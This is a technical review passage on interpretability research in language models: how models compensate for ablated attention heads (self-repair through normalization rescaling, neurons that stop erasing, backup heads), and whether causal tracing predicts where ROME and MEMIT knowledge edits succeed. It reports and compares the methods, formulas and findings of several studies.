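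The test on other models covered eight models from six families, with up to 8 billion parameters. In each, the researchers ablated the four strongest induction heads plus ten further heads chosen by the method, and measured the damage to the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence. The damage exceeded that from ten random heads in all eight models, by a factor of 6.7 on average, though Qwen2.5-7B raised the average with a factor of 22. A gradient-based method that uses only the intact model did about as well, with an average of 6.9, and plain single-head ablation did better in three of the eight models. Any heads that matter to the task would score well on this test, whether or not they were dormant before, so it is weak evidence that the method finds backups in these models.

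Gong and colleagues acknowledge that backups have been documented only for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, and that the method cannot find the primary set of heads itself. Adding unrelated heads to the name movers in that set lowered the AUC, to 0.92 with one and 0.74 with four. Leaving out name movers did much less harm, and a single one was enough for an AUC of 0.94.

Some circuits may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things. The researchers removed the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 85% of the behaviour, then repeated the search on the remaining connections. In all four models, the circuit this second search found reproduced almost none of the behaviour. The search could still have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections.

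## Self-repair on ordinary text and what causes it

Wang and colleagues found backup heads on one type of sentence, and researchers observed the Hydra effect by ablating whole layers on short factual prompts. Either result could have been specific to its setting. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single attention heads on ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), using models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens of The Pile, its training data.

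"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found that models compensated for the ablation of many heads, but only partly, and by amounts that varied greatly from token to token. Some of the compensation came from the rescaling of the residual stream just before the logits, rather than from any attention head or MLP layer.

### One head at a time

For each token, Rushing and Nanda resample ablated one head, using its output on unrelated text, and recorded the change in the logit of the correct next token. They compared this with the change in the head's direct effect:

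self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Self-repair is the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If nothing after the head responds to the ablation, the two changes are equal and self-repair is zero. In one example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. The ablation replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which should add roughly nothing, so the direct effect changes by about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

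This is the direct effect minus the total effect. McGrath et al. had instead added up the responses of the later layers, which leaves out anything that happens outside them.

Self-repair can also be negative. If the logit in the example falls by 0.8, self-repair is −0.3, because the ablation has lowered the logit by more than the head's own contribution. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and set it aside. Since one later component may break while another compensates, the self-repair measured on any token is a net result.

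A typical head has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens. The researchers therefore averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. In every model family tested, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on these tokens.

Because the repair was imperfect, ablating a repaired head still lowered the correct logit on average, though by less than the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda find this somewhat reassuring for circuit research, since researchers looking for a circuit only have to decide which components belong in it. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they should stand out even if ablation understates their effects. But repair may be nearly complete on a narrow task, as it was for the name movers, and uneven repair can cause borderline components to be wrongly included or excluded.

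Self-repair was also noisy. No simple rule, such as "the model restores 70% of every late head's direct effect", fitted the data. When Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M, some heads showed no clear relation between direct effect and loss. One of these had large direct effects, so the model may have been compensating for it almost completely. Earlier work had found a similarly poor relation for whole layers. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that removing a whole layer was too drastic, but removing single heads did not make the relation much clearer.

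On some tokens the repair was larger than the head's direct effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and self-repair adds 0.7, removing the head raises that logit by 0.2. Someone who saw only the ablation result would conclude that the head was harmful, although its output favoured the correct token.

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. Pythia models run the attention and MLP layers of each block in parallel, so only the rescaling and the unembedding come after the last heads.

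### Repair by rescaling

Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scale s that is proportional to the stream's norm. LayerNorm, used in GPT-2 and Pythia, also subtracts a mean, but that step can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The usual formula for the direct effect holds s at its intact value, but a real ablation changes s. This change causes the same kind of self-repair in models that use LayerNorm and in those that use RMSNorm, such as Llama.

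Let r be the residual stream, w the vector that converts it into the correct token's logit, and Δc the change in the output of a last-layer head. Then:

logit before = r · w / s

logit after = (r + Δc) · w / s′

where s′ is the new scale. The change in direct effect, ΔDE, uses the old scale, so it equals Δc · w / s. Substituting gives

logit after = (s / s′) × (logit before + ΔDE)

change in logit = (s / s′ − 1) × logit before + (s / s′) × ΔDE

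If the ablation does not change the scale, the logit changes by ΔDE. If it shrinks the stream, s / s′ is greater than one and the first term pushes a positive logit back up.

Suppose the logit is 10, the ratio s / s′ is 1.02 and ΔDE is −0.5. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51, so the logit changes by −0.31 rather than −0.5. A 2% change in scale has produced a self-repair of 0.19, which is 38% of the head's direct effect.

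The size of this repair depends mainly on the whole logit, to which every component contributes. With the same logit and ratio, removing a head with a direct effect of only 0.1 would raise the logit by about 0.1, because the repair would be larger than the head's effect. An ablation can therefore improve a prediction even if no later component behaves differently.

Rescaling also amplifies the logits of wrong tokens. It makes the model more confident by widening the gaps between logits, but it cannot by itself change the order of the tokens. A ratio of 1.02 widens a gap of 10 between two tokens' logits by 0.2. Rushing and Nanda consider this meaningful, since even a direct effect of 1 is large for a head in many models.

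Their explanation for why an ablation shrinks the stream is that components often promote the same answer, especially on tokens where a head strongly promotes the right one, so the head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. For example, if a stream of length 10 includes a head's output of length 1 in exactly the same direction, removing that output leaves a length of 9. Adding a replacement of length 1 at right angles to the stream increases the length only to about 9.06.

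To check this, they ablated one last-layer head in Pythia-160M and compared the scales on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest:

| Replacement for the head's output | Tokens on which s / s′ exceeded one |
|---|---|
| Output on unrelated text (resample) | 90.66% |
| Average output (mean) | 98.75% |
| Zeros | 100% |

They chose this head because it showed the effect well, so its rates are not typical of all heads. Zero ablation of another last-layer head in the same model sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. Only the rescaling could have caused this. For one GPT-2 small head, however, all three replacements changed the scale by similar amounts.

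It is harder to say how much of self-repair comes from normalization. Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the rest of the self-repair to normalization. In their introduction, they say that normalization accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. But they calculated this figure by dividing the normalization part by the head's direct effect, rather than by the total self-repair, and they used only the top 2% of tokens for each head. Since the raw fractions were often extreme, they also set values below 0% to 0% and values above 100% to 100% before averaging. An average of 30% could mean that normalization restored 30% of the direct effect on every token, or that it restored all of it on three tokens in ten and none on the others. They treat the number as a sign that the effect matters rather than as a precise share.

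*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes another passive source of repair besides normalization, this one inside the attention head. A head's attention weights sum to one, so suppressing one position increases the weights on the others. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two positions with value 1, and no weight to a third with value 0. Its output is 1. Suppressing either of the first two positions gives the other all the weight, so the output is still 1. Suppressing both shifts the weight to the third position, and the output becomes 0.

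Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they tested, with averages ranging from 65 to 1,200 per input across models and datasets. These counts depend on the thresholds they chose. This kind of repair hides the importance of whatever determined where the head attends, but not the importance of the head's output when the whole head is ablated.

### Neurons that stop erasing

Normalization left much of the self-repair unexplained. Some of the rest came from late MLP layers erasing less after the ablation, as McGrath's team had found. Rushing and Nanda called this "anti-erasure" and traced part of it to individual neurons.

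One experiment ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and examined the tokens where that MLP layer compensated most. On most of these tokens, the neuron that compensated most had been lowering the correct logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the correct logit, even though some of its neurons lowered it.

A few neurons often did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Roughly 60% of the neurons in a layer barely changed. The rest shifted by small amounts that partly cancelled out, so the contributions of the top few can add up to more than the whole layer's repair.

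They also found no fixed set of repair neurons. For the Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens. Different neurons may suppress different kinds of words. Llama-7B was a partial exception to the erasure account, because only its top compensating neuron typically opposed the correct token in the intact model.

### Layers as successive drafts

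Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative reason why later components compensate, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each layer updates a draft of the prediction in the residual stream to reduce the remaining error. The idea goes back to work on residual networks by Greff and colleagues (2017) and Jastrzębski and colleagues (2018). It differs from the usual picture of a circuit, in which early layers compute information that specific later layers need.

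On this view, many heads can do the same job, and a head that takes over after an ablation need not have developed as a backup. In the indirect object task, an early component might signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to copy the name does so, and probably also signals that the name has been copied. If an experimenter ablates that head, the original signal remains, and a later head responds by copying the name.

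Rushing and Nanda found some evidence for this by adding a head's output back to the same head's input, as if the head had already done its job. Some heads then contributed less, others contributed more, and some did a mixture of both. For one head in GPT-2 medium, the reduction grew as the amount added rose from one to three to five times the normal output. The backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, without any ablation. When the researchers gave them the residual stream that the main name movers read, the backup heads started copying names in the indirect object task too. But this test is equivalent to zero ablating everything between the two groups of heads, so it is not independent of the ablation results.

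The hypothesis does not seem to cover everything a model does. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that models do not repair induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token. The S-inhibition heads are also part of a multi-step chain that a later layer cannot easily repeat.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), skipping layers in the second half of a model had little effect on what later layers computed, unlike skipping early ones. This fits the idea that late layers adjust the prediction rather than build on one another's work, but it suggests they can respond only to a limited extent when one of them is missing. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes applying a range of layers repeatedly to the same residual stream, with results consistent with gradual refinement.

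Something similar happens in models that predict from tables of data rather than text. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports cases where skipping a layer worsened the prediction read off immediately afterwards, but later layers restored it. In one of the models, TabPFN(2.5), the damage from skipping early layers usually remained.

### Ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argued in October 2026 that the constant linear response described earlier (contribution = own + γλ) alone explains it.

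Their argument starts from what an ablation does to the signal. Take a neuron that helps the model judge statements as true or false, and let a be its activation on one statement and m the midpoint between a and its activation on a matched statement with the opposite answer. Replacing the activation with a value v then gives a dose of

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

As before, a dose of 1 is the normal value and −1 is the value from the opposite statement. Suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so m is 2. Zero ablation on the true statement gives a dose of (0 − 2) / (3 − 2) = −2. This produces a signal for "false" twice as strong as normal, rather than just removing the signal for "true". On the false statement, zero ablation gives a dose of +2, which doubles the correct signal.

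Mean ablation works better on average, but not for every pair. If the dataset mean is 2 and the activations on a pair of statements are 2.6 and 2.4, with a midpoint of 2.5, the dose for the first statement is (2 − 2.5) / (2.6 − 2.5) = −5. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation produced doses of up to 5.1 in absolute value. The dose in resample ablation depends on which value is drawn. A value from another true statement leaves the signal for "true" roughly unchanged, while one from a false statement roughly reverses it. Some of the apparent noise in the model's response could therefore be variation in the dose. This might explain some of the noise on ordinary text, but Ahmad and colleagues did not test it there.

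They measured a component's contribution at a given dose by replacing its activation with the one it would have on the opposite statement at the matching dose, then recording how much the margin between the right and wrong verdicts fell. Unlike the direct effect, this measure includes the component's effects through other components. The clearest example is a neuron in Gemma-2-9B that promotes the word "wrong". Its contribution to the correct verdicts, summed over a true and a false statement, was −2.1 in the intact model and rose to +1.1 when the main neurons were given their values from the opposite statement.

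The size of a slope can also be partly predicted from the model's weights alone. The more closely a later component's input weights matched the vector written by the main neurons, the larger its slope tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This is good evidence that the connection exists before anyone intervenes. However, the match does not predict the sign of the slope, and it was about as closely related to the size of the component's contribution in the intact model.

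Of the seven heads in the indirect object circuit that followed the rule, the copy-suppression head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, seven times the next largest. Five others were backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. Of the three heads that did not follow the rule, two were backups with slopes close to zero. The third, head 11.10, had a curved response because it depended on head 10.7. When the researchers controlled head 10.7 along with the name movers, the response of head 11.10 became nearly straight.

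The evidence for an exactly linear response is weaker than the term "linear law" implies. The test doses lay between those used for fitting, and a curve through the fitted points predicted the responses at those test doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error. So the response is smooth and roughly linear within the normal range and levels off beyond it. Ahmad and colleagues chose their components from those whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the share that followed the rule, 68 of 81, is not an estimate for components in general.

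Two other studies support the idea that layers oppose one another before any ablation. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers partly cancel. When they removed a layer's output from the input to the next layer, the next layer switched from opposing that output to writing in its direction, most strongly in early layers. They caution that this switch may have a different cause from the usual cancellation. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) attributes much of the cancellation to a constant damping by MLP layers, which removes 10–47% of a direction in the residual stream at each layer. Like the partial erasure described earlier, such damping makes the measured effect of an ablation smaller than the direct effect.

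### Why 30% and 4.5% can both be right

Ahmad and colleagues estimate that rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the change in later components' contributions, and at most 0.6% within the normal range of doses. This seems to contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%. Gong and colleagues' result falls between the two: when they ablated the name movers, freezing the normalization scale removed about 20% of the growth in the backup heads' ablation effects. Freezing the scale also made the backup heads easier to distinguish from other heads, raising the AUC from 0.94 to 0.98.

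The three studies asked different questions:

| | Rushing and Nanda | Gong and colleagues | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Predicting ordinary text | Choosing between two names | Judging statements true or false |
| Intervention | Resample one head | Zero three heads | Swap one or two neurons' values for the opposite ones |
| Quantity explained | Loss in the correct logit | Growth in the backup heads' ablation effects | Change in single components' contributions |
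| Part due to normalization | About 30% of the head's direct effect, after clipping | About 20% of the growth | At most 4.5% of the change |

One reason for the gap is that a swap replaces one activation with another rather than removing it, so the stream need not shrink, and in some cases it grew. Ahmad and colleagues accept that deletion tends to shrink the stream and that researchers who delete components should control for this shrinkage.

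The other reason is that rescaling changes each contribution in proportion to its size. When the scale changes by 2%, a logit of 10 gains 0.2, but a neuron that contributes −1 to the verdict changes only to −1.02. In Ahmad and colleagues' measurements on false statements in Gemma, a full swap shrank the stream enough to raise all logits by 8%, more than in the worked example above. The neuron that promotes "wrong" had contributed only −0.72 on these statements, so rescaling would have changed its contribution by −0.06, while the observed change was +1.33. Rescaling also cannot turn a negative contribution into a positive one. The 4.5% therefore shows that normalization does not explain why these neurons' contributions changed sign, but it provides little evidence about how much normalization compensates for the loss of a head.

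The two groups disagree about whether self-repair has a single cause. The linear rule describes a later component's fixed response to a particular signal, so it does not cover rescaling after a deletion. This favours Rushing and Nanda's view that self-repair has several mechanisms. But the linear rule could still describe much of what the later components do. It also fits the heads that contributed less when they received their own output as input, since they responded in proportion and without any ablation.

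Rushing and Nanda recommend that researchers either avoid zero ablation or freeze the normalization scale, and they also suggest path patching. Freezing the scale removes only the self-repair caused by rescaling, so later heads and neurons can still compensate.

### Is "repair" the right word?

Rushing and Nanda write that they first assumed models were repairing themselves on purpose. They became more cautious after finding that normalization caused part of the effect, because that part is a side effect of how models compute their logits. They suggest that many other instances of self-repair could also be uninteresting consequences of giving a model internal states that no real input would produce.

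"Self-repair" is a harmless name for the measured quantity, which is the difference between two numbers, but it describes what the model does much better in some cases than in others. The backup name movers come closest to actual repair. Rescaling restores part of a logit without doing any of the missing head's work, and neurons that stop erasing do not take over that work either.

Ahmad and colleagues write of "the semblance of self-repair", while Gong and colleagues describe some backups as dormant until the main heads are removed. The difference matters most for components that contribute almost nothing in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their linear account does not describe such components and that their experiments do not rule them out.

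## Causal tracing and the success of knowledge edits

In the best-known use of activation patching, researchers in 2022 used it to find where a language model stores facts, then changed individual facts by editing the weights there. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm the location. A year later, another group compared the two results fact by fact and found almost no relation between where patching located a fact and where an edit could change it.

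### Tracing a fact through the model

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "the Space Needle is in the city of Seattle", the subject is "the Space Needle", the relation is "is in the city of" and the object is "Seattle". The paper's method, causal tracing, is activation patching with a noisy subject. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. It obscures which landmark the sentence is about, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely. In the restored run, the experimenter keeps this noise but puts back the clean activation at one token position and one layer.

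The tracing effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Causal tracing is a form of denoising, so it tests whether the restored activations are sufficient to recover the answer. Corrupting the subject with noise can give different results from replacing it with another name.

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, already knew. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring activations near the end of the network, at the last token of the prompt, recovered much of that loss, as expected so close to the prediction. They also found an unexpected second site in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring the residual stream there after layer 15 (counting from zero) recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly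 half of what the noise had removed.

The MLP layers seemed to be responsible. Restoring the output of a single MLP layer did almost nothing, so the researchers restored ten neighbouring ones at a time. At the last subject token, this recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. In another test, they restored the residual stream but froze that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the earliest layers then no longer helped, which suggests that it had worked only because later MLP layers processed the result. Freezing the attention layers made no such difference.

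These are averages, and individual facts could look quite different. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than "Player". For some facts the model was unsure of, no group of MLP layers stood out at the tokens of the subject's name.

Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers retrieve stored facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention heads in later layers copy this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, an idea that got less attention but turned out to be important.

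### ROME and MEMIT

If an MLP layer recalls facts about a subject, it should be possible to change a fact by editing that layer's weights. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which alters only the down-projection matrix W₂ of one MLP layer. They treated W₂ as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the layer's neuron activity at the last token of the subject, and the value is W₂k, the vector the layer adds to the residual stream.

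To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes k, averaged over several short random texts that end in "Space Needle". It then uses gradient descent to find a new value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when v replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the model goes on treating it as a tower. Finally, ROME computes the new matrix directly:

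W₂′ = W₂ + (v − W₂k)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying both sides by k gives W₂′k = v, so the subject now retrieves the new value exactly. For any other key q, the output moves by

(v − W₂k) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction is 1 when q equals k and near zero when the two have little in common. If C is the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and q = (0.1, 1), the fraction is 0.1, so the other subject's output changes by a tenth as much as the edited subject's. The edit has rank one because it changes every output by a multiple of the same vector, v − W₂k.

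To test such edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records. Each record specifies an edit that replaces a true statement with a false one, because earlier benchmarks often used new answers to which the model already gave high probability. It also includes two paraphrases of the prompt and ten prompts about similar subjects whose answers should stay the same. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, for example, should leave the Louvre there. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one on essentially every edited prompt and on 96.4% of paraphrases. On the prompts about similar subjects, the true answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing.

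Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once. They traced facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, and used the test with frozen MLP layers to choose a range, layers 3 to 8 counting from zero. Their method, MEMIT, changes the down-projection matrix in each of the six. With the new keys as the columns of K and the desired values as the columns of V, the change to one matrix is

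Δ = (V − W₂K)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises the total error over old and new associations together. MEMIT computes the change needed in the residual stream at the last of the six layers, then spreads it across all six, starting from the lowest. The first layer supplies a sixth of the change, the second a fifth of what remains, and so on, so that each contributes about equally. After 10,000 simultaneous edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% after applying ROME 10,000 times in a row.

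Meng and colleagues also treated the success of their edits as evidence for the tracing results. When they tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, the edits generalised best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, where the average tracing effect was also largest. They concluded that they had "an accurate understanding" of where and how the model stores facts.

### The comparison fact by fact

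In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether this held for individual facts. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly. For many of these, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that MEMIT edits (layers 4 to 9, counting from one), often at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at every layer, restoring five MLP layers at a time and taking the largest effect at any token. They expressed it as a fraction, where 1 means that the restored activations brought the answer's probability all the way back. They then used ROME to replace the true answer with a false one, separately at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, and scored each edit:

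rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

If a fact is easier to change where the model stores it, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer should have high rewrite scores when edited there. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. It was near zero at most other layers.

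Hase and colleagues also pooled all the layers and asked how much of the variance in the rewrite score a regression could explain:

| Regression uses | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the regression knew which layer had been edited, the tracing effect added 0.1 percentage points.

### How the averages hid this

Hase and colleagues point out that the earlier comparison had averaged both measurements over all the facts. An invented example with two facts shows how averages can agree when individual facts do not:

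| | Fact A | Fact B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing effect at layer 6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Tracing effect at layer 20 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Rewrite score at layer 6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Rewrite score at layer 20 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Layer 6 is a good place to edit, whichever fact one wants to change. Fact B traces to layer 20, but editing it at layer 6 still works better. Tracing seems to predict where editing works because layer 6 scores higher on average for both tracing and edit success. A method that chose the layer from each fact's tracing result would do slightly worse than one that always edited layer 6.

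### Nearly every edit succeeded

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for any measurement to predict. If almost all the edits at a layer succeed completely, the correlation between tracing effects and edit success depends on the few that partly fail and on tiny differences among the rest. A weak correlation is then poor evidence that tracing is irrelevant to editing in general.

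The narrow range also changes what the 94.7% means. Hase and colleagues' regression errors imply that the pooled scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32. Since eight of the nine layers averaged above 0.96, the scores could only spread that widely if edits at the last layer averaged close to zero. Edits there would fail because ROME optimises the MLP output at the subject's last token, and after the last layer no attention head is left to carry that output to the end of the prompt. So the 94.7% mostly reflects the gap between the last layer, where ROME cannot work, and the other eight, which hardly differed from one another.

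A fairer test of tracing is how much it explains of what the layer leaves unexplained. Tracing explains 0.1 of the remaining 5.3 points, or about 2%, which is still very little.

Measures with more room to vary give a better test. Hase and colleagues also scored how well each edit carried over to paraphrases of the prompt. The layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in this score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. When they averaged the scores for the edited prompt, its paraphrases and similar subjects, the correlation with the tracing effect was somewhat negative at most layers. With MEMIT in place of ROME, the layer explained 67.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and tracing again added 0.1 percentage points. The ceiling therefore weakens the main correlation but cannot account for the whole result.

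The negative correlations may have a simple explanation, which nobody seems to have tested. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found in all four of their main models that tracing effects were larger for the facts the model was most confident about. If those facts are also harder to overwrite, larger tracing effects would go with slightly worse edits regardless of location.

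### Making the edit more like the tracing

Tracing measures how well the model recovers a true answer, whereas the usual edit inserts a false one, so perhaps the two tasks were too different. Hase and colleagues tried four other editing problems. Take the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", where the true answer is "Spain" and the usual edit might insert "Sweden":

- Tracing reversal edits the model to give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
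- Fact erasure lowers the probability of "Spain".
- Fact amplification raises the probability of "Spain".
- Fact forcing adds noise to the subject, as tracing does, and edits the model to answer "Spain" anyway.

They ran each problem with ROME, MEMIT on five layers, and ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers with a limit on how much each weight could change. The table shows how much more of the variance in rewrite score, in percentage points, the tracing effect explained beyond the choice of layer.

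| | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual edit | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tracing reversal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Fact erasure | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fact amplification | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fact forcing | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Causal tracing also did not help identify where to erase facts, which is probably the most damaging result for the idea that tracing shows where to intervene. A new fact could plausibly be inserted almost anywhere, but an old one should be easier to remove where the model stores it.

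The relation between tracing effects and edit success was strongest for fact forcing with fine-tuning, where it was positive and statistically significant. Tracing effects explained about 9% of the variance that the choice of layer left unexplained. Hase and colleagues attribute the relation to the noisy subject, because the other editing problems ruled out the choice of answer and the direction of the change as explanations. Noise cannot be sufficient, however, because ROME showed almost no relation on the same problem. Fact forcing also has no practical use, since there is no need for a model to answer correctly about a subject it cannot identify.

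The main result held under many changes to the experiment. Hase and colleagues repeated it on GPT-2 XL and on zsRE, a question-answering dataset. They restored ten layers instead of five, used the tracing effect at the last subject token only, and tried the 2022 study's measures, which gave a correlation of −0.006 at layer 6. They also replaced tracing with zero ablation of MLP outputs, which did not predict edit success any better.

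If a model spreads a fact over many layers, an edit at any layer would affect part of it. To account for this possibility, the researchers also looked separately at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these, including tracing effects raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%.

### What the missing relation could mean

On average, tracing does not seem to locate facts badly. Park and Jo compared it with zero ablation and a gradient-based method in two models, and the three agreed closely about which layers mattered, with rank correlations with tracing between 0.90 and 0.98. The location of a single fact is less certain. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, traced one fact about the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL and got layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how they worded the prompt. These are a few examples chosen to demonstrate a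 software tool, but if they are typical, a trace of one prompt is too unstable to correlate strongly with other measures. The result also depends on how many layers are restored. A ten-layer window makes layer 5 look more important than layers 1 to 4, because layers nearer the ends of the network have fewer neighbours to restore.

Hase and colleagues prefer another interpretation, that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact as it processes a prompt, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. The two experiments do insert different vectors, since tracing restores the activation that the model computed on the clean prompt, while ROME searches for whatever vector produces the new answer. A layer whose normal output contributes little to a fact can still pass on a vector optimised to change it.

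Hase and colleagues also offer a hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer could then override what five or ten other layers contribute. This is close to the 2022 conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact. If that were so, the best layer to edit would not be expected to vary from fact to fact. But later layers depend on receiving the right input, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream. The evidence on this point is less clear than either group implies. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues for the finding that transformer layers can change places with little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite the same study for the damage that rearranging layers can do.

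The last two explanations are compatible, and both fit the results better than the idea that tracing is worthless. They leave open whether an edited fact works like one the model learned in training. Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that Elon Musk was born in Germany. When they converted the residual stream into token scores after each layer, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. In the unedited model, "South", the first word of "South Africa", became the top token only at layer 42. In this example, at least, the edit seems to override the model's usual way of recalling the fact. It may do so through dormant directions, which hardly vary on normal text but affect the output when set to unusual values.

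Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with drawing attention to the MLP layers at the last subject token, where ROME does work better on average than at other tokens. They add that this evidence also consists of averages, and that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger. The choice of MLP layers over attention layers was based more on editing experiments than on tracing, since both kinds of layer can have large tracing effects.

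Hase and colleagues' result does undermine the use of successful edits to confirm a location. An edit that works at layer 6 is weak evidence of where the model stored the fact if it would have worked nearly as well at layer 21. They list about a dozen earlier studies that had tested their claims about location by intervening at the claimed locations. Such a test needs to compare the claimed location with others, separately for each fact or behaviour.

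### Newer models

Some researchers soon stopped relying on tracing to choose a layer. Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, cited Hase and colleagues as their reason for trying every layer of Llama-3-8B with 1,000 separate edits. Layer 1, counting from zero, worked best. *Moir* (2026) reports that tracing in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B peaks at layer 4, and uses tracing to choose six neighbouring layers to edit in that model and two others. The two studies edited different numbers of layers, so their results are only loosely comparable.

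Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the fact-by-fact comparison on a newer model, but several studies from 2026 bear on it indirectly. Park and Jo traced facts in LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in hidden tokens over several passes instead of generating text from left to right. All four had the familiar site in the early and middle MLP layers at the last subject token. Across the layers of the diffusion models, the rank correlation between average tracing effect and average edit success was 0.98 for LLaDA but only 0.33 for Dream. Even the 0.98 is a correlation between averages, so it does not conflict with Hase and colleagues' result. Park and Jo chose their editing layers by measuring which ones worked.

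Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, measured how much choosing the best layer for each fact could improve edits. They edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B with a later version of ROME, tried every layer for each fact, and compared each fact's best layer with the best single layer for the whole dataset. The figures below are rewrite accuracies, the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicted correctly.

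| | Best layer for each fact | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B, CounterFact | 100.0% | 99.95% |
| Gemma3-12B, CounterFact | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | 89.0% | 82.6% |
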